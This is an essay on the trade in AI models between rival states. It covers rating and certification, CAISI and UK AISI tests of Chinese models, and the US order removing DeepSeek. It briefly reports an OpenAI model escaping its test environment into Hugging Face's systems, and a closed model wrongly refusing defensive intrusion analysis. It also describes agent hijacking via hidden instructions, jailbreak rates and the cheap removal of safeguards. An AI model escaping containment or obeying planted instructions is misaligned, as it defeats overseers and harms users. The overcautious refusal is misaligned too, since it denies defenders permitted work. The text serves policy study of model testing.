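# AI Models Traded Between Rival Countries and the Role of a Rating Body

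## What it means to import an AI model and what a rating adds

A country imports an AI model when people or firms there use a model that a developer in another country trained. Anyone who holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model and alter it. Most of the leading models come from the United States and China, so most other countries import from one or both, and American firms also use Chinese models heavily. By mid-2026, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models handled roughly 61% of the text on OpenRouter, a large service that routes requests to competing models. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model files. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices, so its figure probably overstates the Chinese share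 of all use, but the trade is clearly large.

The importing state is the one that receives the model, and the exporting state is the developer's home country. When the two are rivals, the importing state often has little information it can trust, because developers publish their own test results and a rival government has no particular reason to believe them. A model is unrated if the importing state accepts no test result for it, however many tests others have run. A rating body is an organisation that tests models, or checks those who test them, and issues ratings or certificates. How much such a body could achieve depends partly on how the model reaches the importing state.

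### Three routes across a border

The simplest route is hosted access. The weights stay on the servers of the provider or a cloud company, and the user sends requests and receives answers over the internet. Tech Policy Press wrote that this gives the user access to a capability across the border without possession of the technology. It is unsettled whether American law treats this as an export. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, to deny foreign nationals access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* pointed out that a user of Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code, which makes it doubtful that the company "releases" any technology when the model answers.

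An importing state can control this route fairly well, because the service needs a live connection and usually an app, a payment and a company that responds to regulators. The Chinese developer DeepSeek faced such controls early in 2025. Italy's privacy regulator ordered a nationwide block on 28 January, and Fortune (2025) reported bans on government systems or devices in Taiwan, Australia and South Korea by 6 February. South Korea's data protection authority then suspended new downloads after DeepSeek acknowledged that it had neglected some of the country's privacy rules. The service returned at the end of April, according to Insurance Journal (2026). But people who had already installed the app could keep using it during the suspension, as DW reported at the time.

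But such a block is all or nothing. If the importing state lets the service in, it cannot see what happens to its citizens' data on a foreign server, and it cannot easily tell whether the provider has replaced the model since the last test. A rating of a hosted model covers only the version that was tested, so either the importing state trusts the provider to keep serving that version, or someone must test the model again.

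Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model as files from public repositories and file-sharing networks. A company can then run the model inside a data centre with no outside connection, where, as Tom's Hardware noted, regulators have little means of seeing which model is running. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an August 2026 essay that favours restrictions on Chinese models, concedes that a ban cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Running a model locally keeps data from flowing back to the developer's country and prevents anyone there from tampering with the connection, but it does not remove what training put into the weights, including political slant and security flaws.

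Whoever holds a model's weights can also change them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House Select Committee on China, put the computing cost of removing the safeguards from a recent model by the Chinese developer Zhipu at a few thousand dollars. (Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse dangerous requests.) A rating of an open-weight model therefore has to cover both how the model behaves on release and what it can do without its safeguards.

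A state can still regulate the hosts that serve one copy of a model to many users. The Commerce Department used its programme for securing information technology supply chains to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky in 2024 and Chinese connected-car technology in 2025. Just Security argued that the department could use the same power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or routing traffic to Chinese services. In July 2026 The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* listed milder tools: procurement rules, security warnings and an order imposing security duties and liability on American hosts. These measures would have little effect on a startup that runs a model on its own machines and has no government customers.

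Imports are hardest to track when the foreign model is a component, which a domestic company adapts and sells under its own name. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the congressional investigation found this at well-known firms. Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool Cursor on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. The two committee chairmen want restrictions, and their account reflects that, but this part of their case rests on what the companies themselves reported. They worry that a company can download a model once, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin.

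It is also hard to define what counts as a foreign model, because companies mix their own data into a foreign base model until nobody can separate the two. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* raises the question of how a ban would treat a Chinese model that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. The state can't stop the finished product at the border because it never crossed it. Instead, the state has to either make sellers disclose which base models they use or refuse to buy products that contain certain ones.

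### Ratings, certificates and licences

When models cross borders this easily, much depends on what cloud companies, purchasing departments and ordinary buyers know about them. The established way to get this information is conformity assessment, the testing, inspection and certification that show whether a product meets a standard. *AI Certification* (Kuch and Kirmes) describes how it works from the viewpoint of DAkkS, the German accreditation body. The provider can assess its own product (first party), an organisation with an interest as a user can assess it (second party), or an independent accredited body can do so (third party). Under the international standards, only a third party may issue a certification. By that scheme, a developer's own safety report is a first-party assessment, and a government that tests a rival's model before using it is closer to the second party than to the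 third.

The terms for the results differ in what they commit anyone to:

- A **rating** is a published judgment of a model's capabilities or risks. It has no legal force of its own, and readers decide for themselves how good is good enough.
- A **certification** is a formal statement that a product, firm or country meets a set standard. Somebody must have fixed the threshold beforehand.
- A **licence** is a state's permission to do something. A state can make it depend on a certificate, and can also refuse it for reasons that have nothing to do with the product. Confusingly, the same word covers a developer's terms for using its weights. The licence of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, for instance, requires companies that sell access to models and take in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.
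- **Accreditation** is a check on the checkers. An accreditation body examines whether a laboratory or certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.
- **Mutual recognition** is an agreement by which each state accepts tests or certificates issued in the other.

Accreditation makes mutual recognition practical, because an importing state can hardly inspect every foreign laboratory but can accept the word of an accreditation body that has. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade treats accreditation as one ground for confidence in test results from the exporting country, as ILAC's *The World Trade Organization’s Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* explains on behalf of the world's accreditation bodies. In the full chain, a laboratory in the exporting state tests a model, a certifier there issues the certificate, an accreditation body vouches for the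 laboratory and the certifier, and the importing state admits the model without testing it again.

For AI models, the weakest part of the chain is laboratory testing. Kuch and Kirmes consider the procedures for certification largely ready, but they find that agreed measures and thresholds are missing: how much bias in a dataset is too much, what makes a model "robust", and which standard test would give the same result in two laboratories. For complex neural networks, they fall back on certifying the developer's management system, which is how the firm organises and monitors its work. That may be enough between friendly countries, but it is a poor substitute for testing the model when the countries are rivals, because the importing state often doubts the firm itself and the government it answers to.

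### Why unseen quality can close a market

The economic case for certificates goes back to *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), which uses second-hand cars as its example ("lemon" is American slang for a bad car). Only the owner knows how good a car is, so good and bad cars have to sell at the same price.

In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2. An owner values a car at its quality and a buyer values it at one and a half times that, so with full information both could gain from trade. Suppose instead that buyers cannot see quality and the price is *p*. Only owners whose cars have a quality below *p* will sell. The average quality on offer is then *p*/2, which buyers value at three quarters of *p*, so they refuse to buy. A lower price does not help, because owners of the better remaining cars withdraw them and average quality falls with the price. As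 a result, no one trades at any price. Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty therefore includes the honest business that never takes place.

He listed institutions that grow up to counter this, including guarantees, brand names, and licences or diplomas that certify skill. A certifier has to be credible. In his example, talented pupils from unreliable schools lose out because employers do not trust the school's assessment. Such institutions are also large by nature, so they can concentrate power in harmful ways. Both concerns are relevant to any body that would rate models for several countries at once.

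Buyers cannot see many of an AI model's qualities. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) sorts these into two kinds. "Credence" attributes, such as whether a system is secure against rare threats, can be detected only through many observations or at great cost. "Potemkin" attributes, such as how thoroughly the developer tested the system before release, cannot be observed from outside at all. A certifier can collect more observations than a single buyer can, and can ask the developer for inside information. To be accurate, it has to repeat its assessments and use independent assessors who gather their own evidence instead of relying on the applicant's documents. Open weights make part of this easier because anyone can test the model without asking permission, but the developer's records are still unavailable unless the developer shares them.

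The comparison with used cars is imperfect. Many open-weight models cost nothing to download, so they have no price that could fall, and much of the damage from an unsafe model harms people who never chose it. A developer may also be unsure how safe its own model is, while a car owner usually knows the car's condition. The importing state acts on the public's behalf, and if it cannot tell safe models from unsafe ones, its crudest option is to judge them by country of origin. A careful developer is then treated the same as a careless one from the same country. Akerlof also noticed that when buyers judge by a group average, the reward for good quality goes mostly to the group, so the individual seller has less reason to provide it.

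### How much a test is worth

In this invented example, the importing state's decision depends on the test and on how much the state trusts the tester. Suppose a safe foreign model is worth 10 to the state in arbitrary units, an unsafe one is worth −40, and 30% of the models on offer are unsafe. A ban is worth 0.

Admitting every model yields an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 per model, so a ban is the rational choice even though seven in ten models are good.

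Now a rating body offers a test that catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The importing state admits only models that pass. Safe models that pass add 0.7 × 0.9 × 10 = 6.3, and unsafe models that pass subtract 0.3 × 0.1 × 40 = 1.2. The net value is 5.1 per model offered, compared with 7 for a perfect test, so the ban no longer makes sense.

That calculation assumes the 90% is accurate. If the importing state suspects that the rater is lenient with some developers, or lacks the access needed to find hidden faults, it will use a lower figure than the advertised one. The table changes only this figure.

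| Unsafe models that the importer thinks the test catches | Unsafe share among models that pass | Value of admission |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.5% | 5.1 |
| 70% | 12.5% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 19.2% | 0.3 |
| 47.5% | 20% | 0 |
| 30% | 25% | −2.1 |

If the importer believes the test catches fewer than 47.5% of unsafe models, it returns to a ban, even if the test is as good as before. At 47.5%, one admitted model in five would be unsafe, and a single loss of 40 cancels four gains of 10. Raising the true catch rate from 90% to 95% would add 0.6 for an importer who believes the result, whereas convincing a sceptic that the rate is 90% rather than 50% adds 4.8. The importer's trust in the rater therefore matters as much as the quality of the test, and much more in this range.

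Rival states often suspect that a rater is dishonest, not just less accurate than claimed. Suppose the importing state thinks the rater is either honest and catches 90% of unsafe models, or controlled by the exporting state and passes every unsafe model from that state. Admitting the models is then worthwhile only if the importer puts the chance of honesty above about 53%. Older industries offer some evidence on how far raters favour their home country or whoever pays them. An importer can also lose by overestimating the rater's accuracy. If it believes the rater catches 90% of unsafe models when the true figure is 40%, it admits the models and loses 0.9 on each one offered.

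Two of the assumptions are questionable. The first is the size of the harm. If an unsafe model could help with a serious cyberattack and the harm were 400 instead of 40, the test would have to catch almost 95% of unsafe models before admitting models was worthwhile, and the 90% test would fall short even if it were completely trusted. The second is that a ban has a value of zero, which is true only if the ban works. If half the use of downloadable models continued anyway, both safe and unsafe, the ban would be worth −2.5. A published rating could then also guide people the ban does not reach.

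### What each side wants

The importing state wants capable, cheap models without hidden faults, and it wants to avoid depending on a rival for them. The House Homeland Security Committee fears that Chinese models that are cheap to adopt will become expensive to replace, and at the G7 summit in June 2026 President Macron of France complained that Washington could switch off American models overnight. Companies in the importing state mostly want access. In a survey that the startup investor Y Combinator and others cited to the US government, nearly half of the founders who answered built products on open-weight models. The exporting state wants customers and influence abroad, though it may prefer to keep its strongest models at home, and it is reluctant to let a rival's agency decide which of its products are fit for sale. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes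 admitting any model that passes American safety tests, but grants that China might refuse to submit to them, even though China itself screens models before release. The developer would like one assessment that opens many markets. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) found that firms are already unsure which of the many national rules and standards to follow and whom to hire to check them. A careful developer also gains from a rating that distinguishes it from careless developers in its own country, provided that it does not have to hand over its weights or training methods to get one. The three parties' interests conflict over how closely the rater examines a model, because a closer examination gives the importing state more reason to believe the result but may require the developer and its government to reveal more.

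## American tests of Chinese models and the removal of DeepSeek

When a model's weights are open, an importing state can skip part of this bargaining and test the model directly. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the standards agency NIST, does this testing. It published five assessments of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Also in July 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and anything built on its models. The department based the order mainly on the fact that DeepSeek and its servers are in China, rather than on the tests. CAISI has never set a score that would admit or exclude a model.

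### Five assessments

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models, and CAISI started with three from DeepSeek. In September 2025 it compared them with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies and kept them private. The best American model won on almost every benchmark. Its lead was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where it solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model performed about as well as DeepSeek at 35% lower cost on average.

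The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In agent hijacking, as CAISI explains it, someone hides instructions in an email, website or code repository that an AI agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's safeguards, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models when tested on what Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek*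 (2025) described as a dataset of politically sensitive questions.

The next assessment covered Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025. CAISI assessed the model's capability, censorship and number of downloads, but not hijacking or safeguards. It found the model the most capable from China so far, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's. Kimi solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, though it beat every American model in the comparison on one set of mathematics problems. To measure censorship, CAISI asked questions in four languages and counted the share of Communist Party talking points that the model's answers agreed with. The share was about 26% in Chinese, 7% in English and very low in Spanish and Arabic. A single censorship rating would therefore mislead some countries, because the level of censorship depends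 on the language their citizens use.

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged about eight months behind the American frontier. The figure comes from item response theory, a method for scoring school exams that estimates both the pupils' ability and the difficulty of the questions. Each model *i* has a capability θ*ᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and the chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where σ turns any number into a probability. If capability equals difficulty, the chance is one half. CAISI fits these values to the results of 35 models and converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase in capability multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

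DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, the formula gives Opus 4.6 about a 76% chance of success and GPT-5.5 about 93%. CAISI found that V4's capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5, an American model released eight months earlier. The method gives each model a single level of capability for all subjects, which hides differences between subjects. V4 matched GPT-5.5 on one set of mathematics problems, with 96%, but scored 46% on a test of abstract reasoning where GPT-5.5 scored 79%.

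By July 2026 CAISI was reporting in much more detail. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities close to those of Opus 4.6 from February. CAISI downloaded the weights, ran them on its own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly. Z.ai had published no results on cyber capability, hijacking or safeguards, so CAISI's tests gave buyers information they could not get from the developer.

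For the hijacking test, CAISI put the model in a simulated office with emails, a calendar and documents, and planted attacks in them. None of the 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not for as long as the American closed models. These results differ greatly from DeepSeek's ten months earlier, which undermines any rule that treats Chinese models as equally easy to hijack.

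GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used a jailbreak. But it never refused in ten tasks, each up to 300 steps long, that involved developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and whose wording did not suggest malice. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI did not check whether these answers were correct.

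CAISI counted the missing refusals as a weakness, which they are for a tester worried about misuse, but a model that refuses less can also help a defender. When an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, the model repository, staff there asked a closed American model to analyse the intrusion. It refused because its guardrails misclassified the request as a hacking attempt. According to Just Security, Hugging Face then did the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own machines. A rating that rewarded every refusal would have placed the American model above GLM-5.2, even though GLM-5.2 was the more useful of the two to Hugging Face.

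CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 describes the limits of its tests. In the safeguard tests, the American models ran with their companies' extra filters on, as they do for the public, while GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would for a user who downloaded the weights. These conditions are realistic, but they compare a managed service with a downloaded model. CAISI did not test Z.ai's hosted version, which might behave differently, or copies modified to remove refusals. It therefore calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

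### The joint test of Kimi K3

Kimi K3 came out as a hosted model on 16 July 2026, and Moonshot promised the weights by 27 July. The joint assessment appeared on 23 July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only cyber capability, and its main results were these:

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
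| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | significantly higher |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench, out of 41 tasks | 0 | not stated | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built ExploitBench from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that repairs it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns partial credit for milestones such as crashing the program or reading its memory, so Kimi K3 could score 32% without ever reaching the last milestone, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target machine.

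The network test, called "The Last Ones", simulates a company with about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models completed it in six and seven. One success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1% to about 44%. The simulation also has no defenders or alarms, and its designers deliberately built in a path for the attack. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in.

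The testers ran only a selection of their cyber tests "due to the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup", without explaining further. Since the weights were not yet public, they presumably had to use a hosted version instead of running their own copy, as CAISI had done with GLM-5.2. Because of the smaller selection of tests, Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. An importing state that wants a result before the weights are released needs the developer's help or has to accept a more limited test.

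Kimi K3's lag behind the American models is also less reassuring than it may seem. The testers switched off the American companies' filters to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have those filters on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in any of these tests. An ordinary attacker can therefore use all of Kimi K3's ability but only part of the stronger American models' ability.

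The joint assessment gives GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on ExploitBench, but CAISI's own report less than a week earlier gave it 21.4%, with a margin of 0.9. Neither document explains the difference. It matters little when comparing GLM-5.2 with models that score 40% or 57%, but it would matter if a licence required a score below, say, 23%.

The results of CAISI's July tests are still valid for GLM-5.2, but within two or three months they had become a poor guide to what Chinese open-weight models can do. In those tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

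### How far the results can be trusted

CAISI has two jobs that are hard to combine. It measures whether foreign models are safe to use, and under the AI Action Plan it also assesses the state of international competition, including the capabilities of "adversary AI systems". When the first DeepSeek report came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, said it proved that "American AI dominates". In its own text, CAISI was more careful. It called the results preliminary, said its measurements had known methodological limitations, and said it was not claiming that any model was better overall, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* noted.

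The same score can count against a model in one of these jobs and in its favor in the other. In 2025 CAISI listed low scores on cyber tasks among DeepSeek's shortcomings. But for an importer worried about cyberattacks, a model that is bad at hacking is safer, and by the time of Kimi K3 the testers were using such scores mainly to measure danger. A rating body would have to say whether it is using a score to measure ability or danger.

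The fiercest published attack on the 2025 report came from Hartford, a developer of uncensored models, who called it "a political hit piece disguised as science" in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. His best argument is that the report blurs DeepSeek's app and its downloadable weights when it counts downloads while warning of national security risks, although a local copy sends no data to China. He also points out that the report contains no evidence of backdoors or spying in the weights. This is a fair correction to the alarm that followed, but it does not undermine the main security findings, because a model that follows instructions hidden in an email does so wherever it runs.

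He also complains that CAISI compared DeepSeek with too few open models, did not test American models for American bias, and used private benchmarks that nobody else can reproduce. The first complaint is partly wrong, since the comparison included OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has open weights. The second seems right, because a country importing models from both the United States and China would want to know about both countries' biases, and a rater that tests for only one is serving its own government.

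Private benchmarks are a harder problem, because there is a good reason to keep tests secret. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then shows little. In the V4 assessment, DeepSeek V4 scored 74% on a well-known public test of software engineering and GPT-5.5 scored 81%, but on PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret, they scored 44% and 78%. This could mean that DeepSeek trained on the public test, but PortBench may just be harder. Only CAISI can investigate, and China has no reason to trust what it reports.

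The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* made a related objection to the V4 assessment, suggesting that CAISI may have a political agenda. It noted that CAISI's chart shows the gap between American and Chinese models widening, while an index by the independent firm Artificial Analysis shows it roughly constant. Other estimates of the lag are somewhat shorter than CAISI's eight months. DeepSeek's own technical paper puts V4 three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the lag had shrunk from between six and ten months during 2025 to about four months in some cases, according to Dagens PS's *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*, which cited the Financial Times. These bodies used different tests at different times, so CAISI's figure could be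 an honest result, but it is the longest of the recent estimates and comes from the government with the most interest in a long lag.

CAISI does not seem to have answered its critics point by point, but its later reports address some of their criticisms. It said that it chose its benchmarks for V4 in advance, not by result. It now says plainly when it has run the weights itself. It has also published findings that favour Chinese models. V4 was cheaper than the comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, reversing the 2025 finding on cost, and GLM-5.2 did well on hijacking tests. An office that only wanted to make Chinese models look bad would probably have left these findings out, so the measurements deserve more trust than the speeches about them.

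The selection of tests is a weaker spot. CAISI has not run the same set on every model:

| Model (month of publication) | Capability | Agent hijacking | Safeguards | Political censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 and V3.1 (September 2025) | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | yes | no | no | yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | yes | no | no | no |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | yes | yes | yes | no |
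| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | cyber only | no | during cyber tests only | no |

Only the oldest assessment covers all four subjects, which would be a problem for anyone who wanted to admit Chinese models based on test results. The gaps also make it easier to generalise too far. The Just Security essay that favours restrictions says CAISI has found that Chinese models grow closer to the party line with every release, in Chinese, English and other languages. But Kimi K2 Thinking was about as censored as an earlier DeepSeek model in Chinese, and less censored in English.

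Its writer, who led AI diplomacy at the State Department, complains more convincingly about delay. CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results stayed inside the Commerce Department for months because its leaders could not decide what to do with them. The Kimi K3 assessment came out seven days after the model's release. He estimates that $60 million a year would pay for regular testing, and he wants close allies to run joint assessments to make it harder for China to dismiss the results as protectionism. Joint work with the United Kingdom makes results more credible in Europe, but it would probably do less to persuade Beijing because the two testers are allies.

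### The order against DeepSeek

On 24 July 2026, one day after the Kimi K3 assessment, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin signed an order excluding DeepSeek from civilian federal agencies. The order became public on 19 October. It was issued under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which lets the government exclude technology products that threaten its supply chain, and it followed a recommendation from a council of agencies that reviews such threats. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of its terms. Agencies must stop buying products from DeepSeek and its affiliates and remove those they have. They must also remove other companies' products built with what the order calls DeepSeek implementations, even if the supplier sells the model under its own name.

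The order leaves out the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, which fall under other authorities. Congress had already covered the Pentagon in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, which requires the department to remove any AI made by DeepSeek or by High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, and bars contractors from using it in their defence work. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for purposes including research and testing. The section also requires him to consider excluding AI from any company based in China or another listed country if he finds that the AI poses a risk to national security.

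A civilian agency can ask for an exception too. It must name the product, explain why the product is needed (for instance, for a critical function) and propose other ways of reducing the risk. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security, evaluates each request, according to ExecutiveGov (2026), and the Secretary must review the whole order every year. But agencies had only 60 days from the order's issuance to apply. If that period began when the order was signed, it ended around 22 September, almost four weeks before outside suppliers could read the order. None of the reported terms would let DeepSeek earn readmission by passing a test.

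The immediate effect was probably small, because many agencies had already blocked DeepSeek early in 2025. FedScoop's *Federal workers rarely seek DeepSeek, but it's happened* reported that the Department of Agriculture recorded only one attempt to reach it between January and June of that year. The part about other companies' products may matter more, because nobody knows how many of them contain DeepSeek.

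The department gave several grounds. Sorting them by what they concern shows how few are about the model itself:

| Stated ground | What it concerns | Applies to a copy on an agency's own servers? |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese law gives the state extensive access to private companies' infrastructure | Jurisdiction | Not to data that stays on those servers |
| Prompts and answers go to servers in China and could reveal intelligence about Americans or government programmes | Hosted service and jurisdiction | No |
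| Registration collects personal data and may track users | App and hosted service | No |
| Researchers found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | App | No |
| The models may contain malware or other vulnerabilities | Model | Yes |
| The models may produce inaccurate, biased or harmful content | Model | Yes |

MeriTalk reported the last of these grounds, and several accounts include the others. The order cited research on the iPhone app to support its claim that the models may contain malware, according to IBTimes UK, but a flaw in an app is not evidence of malware in a model's weights. CAISI's findings on hijacking would have made a stronger case against the models, but the press accounts of the order do not mention them.

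The order covers more than its main grounds support. If an American supplier runs DeepSeek's weights on American servers, no prompt goes to China and nobody registers with DeepSeek. Only the two grounds about the model still apply, and those are the ones that tests could at least partly examine, though how well tests would detect a planted fault is a difficult question. The department could answer that it has no practical way to inspect every supplier's set-up, and that a simple rule is safer. That argument is reasonable, but it rests on the difficulty of enforcement rather than on the risk to data.

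The order is better justified for the hosted service. The department is concerned about what the Chinese government could demand from the company in the future. Even a perfect score on a model test would not remove that concern, because a test only measures how a product behaves when it is tested. Changing who holds the data could remove it, for example by using an American host that inspectors check for connections to China. A rating body could certify that arrangement, but it would be examining a data centre and its contracts rather than a model.

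China replied on 20 October. A foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China opposed "the overstretching of the concept of national security", and the commerce ministry accused the United States of using security as a pretext for containing China, CNA's *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* reported. The ministry demanded that Washington revoke its "discriminatory" measures and make full use of the two countries' dialogue on AI, according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus* (2026). It also threatened to take "all necessary measures". In these statements, neither ministry disputed a test result or offered to let anyone test DeepSeek. They had little reason to, because the order did not say that DeepSeek had failed a test, and passing one would not have got it back into government systems.

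### Restricting by test or by origin

Supporters of testing want to replace this kind of order with a condition that any model could meet. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, published by Just Security, proposes that every capable model, American or Chinese, should have to pass tests for help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. The government could still withdraw a model if later tests found a fault. It argues that banning Chinese open models on safety grounds while allowing American ones would be protectionism. If a Chinese developer had copied an American model, the American developer could bring a case before the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, copyrights or trade secrets.

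The Commerce Department's rules on Kaspersky and connected cars are precedents for the opposite approach. The department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in June 2024 because Russian law requires the company to cooperate with the intelligence services and antivirus software has deep access to users' computers. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked. The connected-car rule of January 2025 went further, covering a whole category of technology designed, developed or supplied by anyone in China or Russia.

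Both precedents fit a hosted Chinese model well. They fit downloaded weights less well, because antivirus software stays in contact with its maker, which sends it updates, while Moonshot cannot reach a copy of Kimi K3 that runs on a closed American network. Downloaded weights might be more like a textbook by a foreign author, which may contain errors or slanted history but cannot report on its reader. That analogy stops holding once the model acts as an agent with access to files and email, because a fault from training can then do damage without any help from the model's maker. The security firm CrowdStrike found a similar problem in DeepSeek's R1, which was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts touched on subjects sensitive to the Communist Party.

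The Just Security essay that recommends these precedents proposes combining them with testing. NIST would write standards for a trustworthy model. It cannot make them binding, but cloud companies and large buyers might adopt them, and federal purchasing rules could follow, as happened with NIST's guidance on protecting sensitive government information. Test results would then determine which models, developers and uses a Commerce Department rule should restrict. A model from any country that met the standards would count as safe, though the essay says no Chinese model would currently come close.

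This approach gives Chinese developers little reason to cooperate by spending money on passing an American test or showing the testers anything that is not already public, because the same essay calls for the United States to "degrade" China's AI developers through tighter chip controls and sanctions, whatever their models score. The approach can still give American buyers information they need. Microsoft said in 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek's R1 before hosting it, but according to its current documentation, it has not evaluated models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, and leaves that to the customer.

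A government that excludes models by origin does not need agreed thresholds, which do not yet exist, and also avoids faults that no test has found. But American models can be up to 30 times more expensive per unit of text than Chinese ones, according to a congressional report described in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026). Exclusion also removes the reward for improvement, because Z.ai would gain nothing from the progress it made against hijacking between one generation of models and the next. The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill from June 2025, offered a compromise in which the government would keep a list of AI systems from adversary countries and provide a way to get off it. That option would be meaningful only if a model could leave the list by passing tests, and not just by no longer counting as a product of an adversary country.

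Uren doubts that there is a strong security case for singling out Chinese models. The congressional report warns that ordinary evaluations may miss problems in them, and he replies that this is true of any AI system. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it treats all model inputs and outputs as untrusted, checks the model files for tampering and puts several overlapping controls around the models. Uren prefers this approach. It works without a rating body or a ban, but it requires a competent security team. Buyers without one, such as a small clinic or a town council, would gain most from a published rating.

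Industry mostly favored keeping open models available. On 27 July 2026, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, 179 companies published a letter asking the government to preserve American developers' access to open models "with proportionate safeguards". OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon signed later. Chinese models prompted the letter, but it did not mention China and so left open whether safeguards could depend on a model's origin. Anthropic did not sign. It opposed a general ban on open weights but wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models and measures against Chinese companies that train on the outputs of American models.

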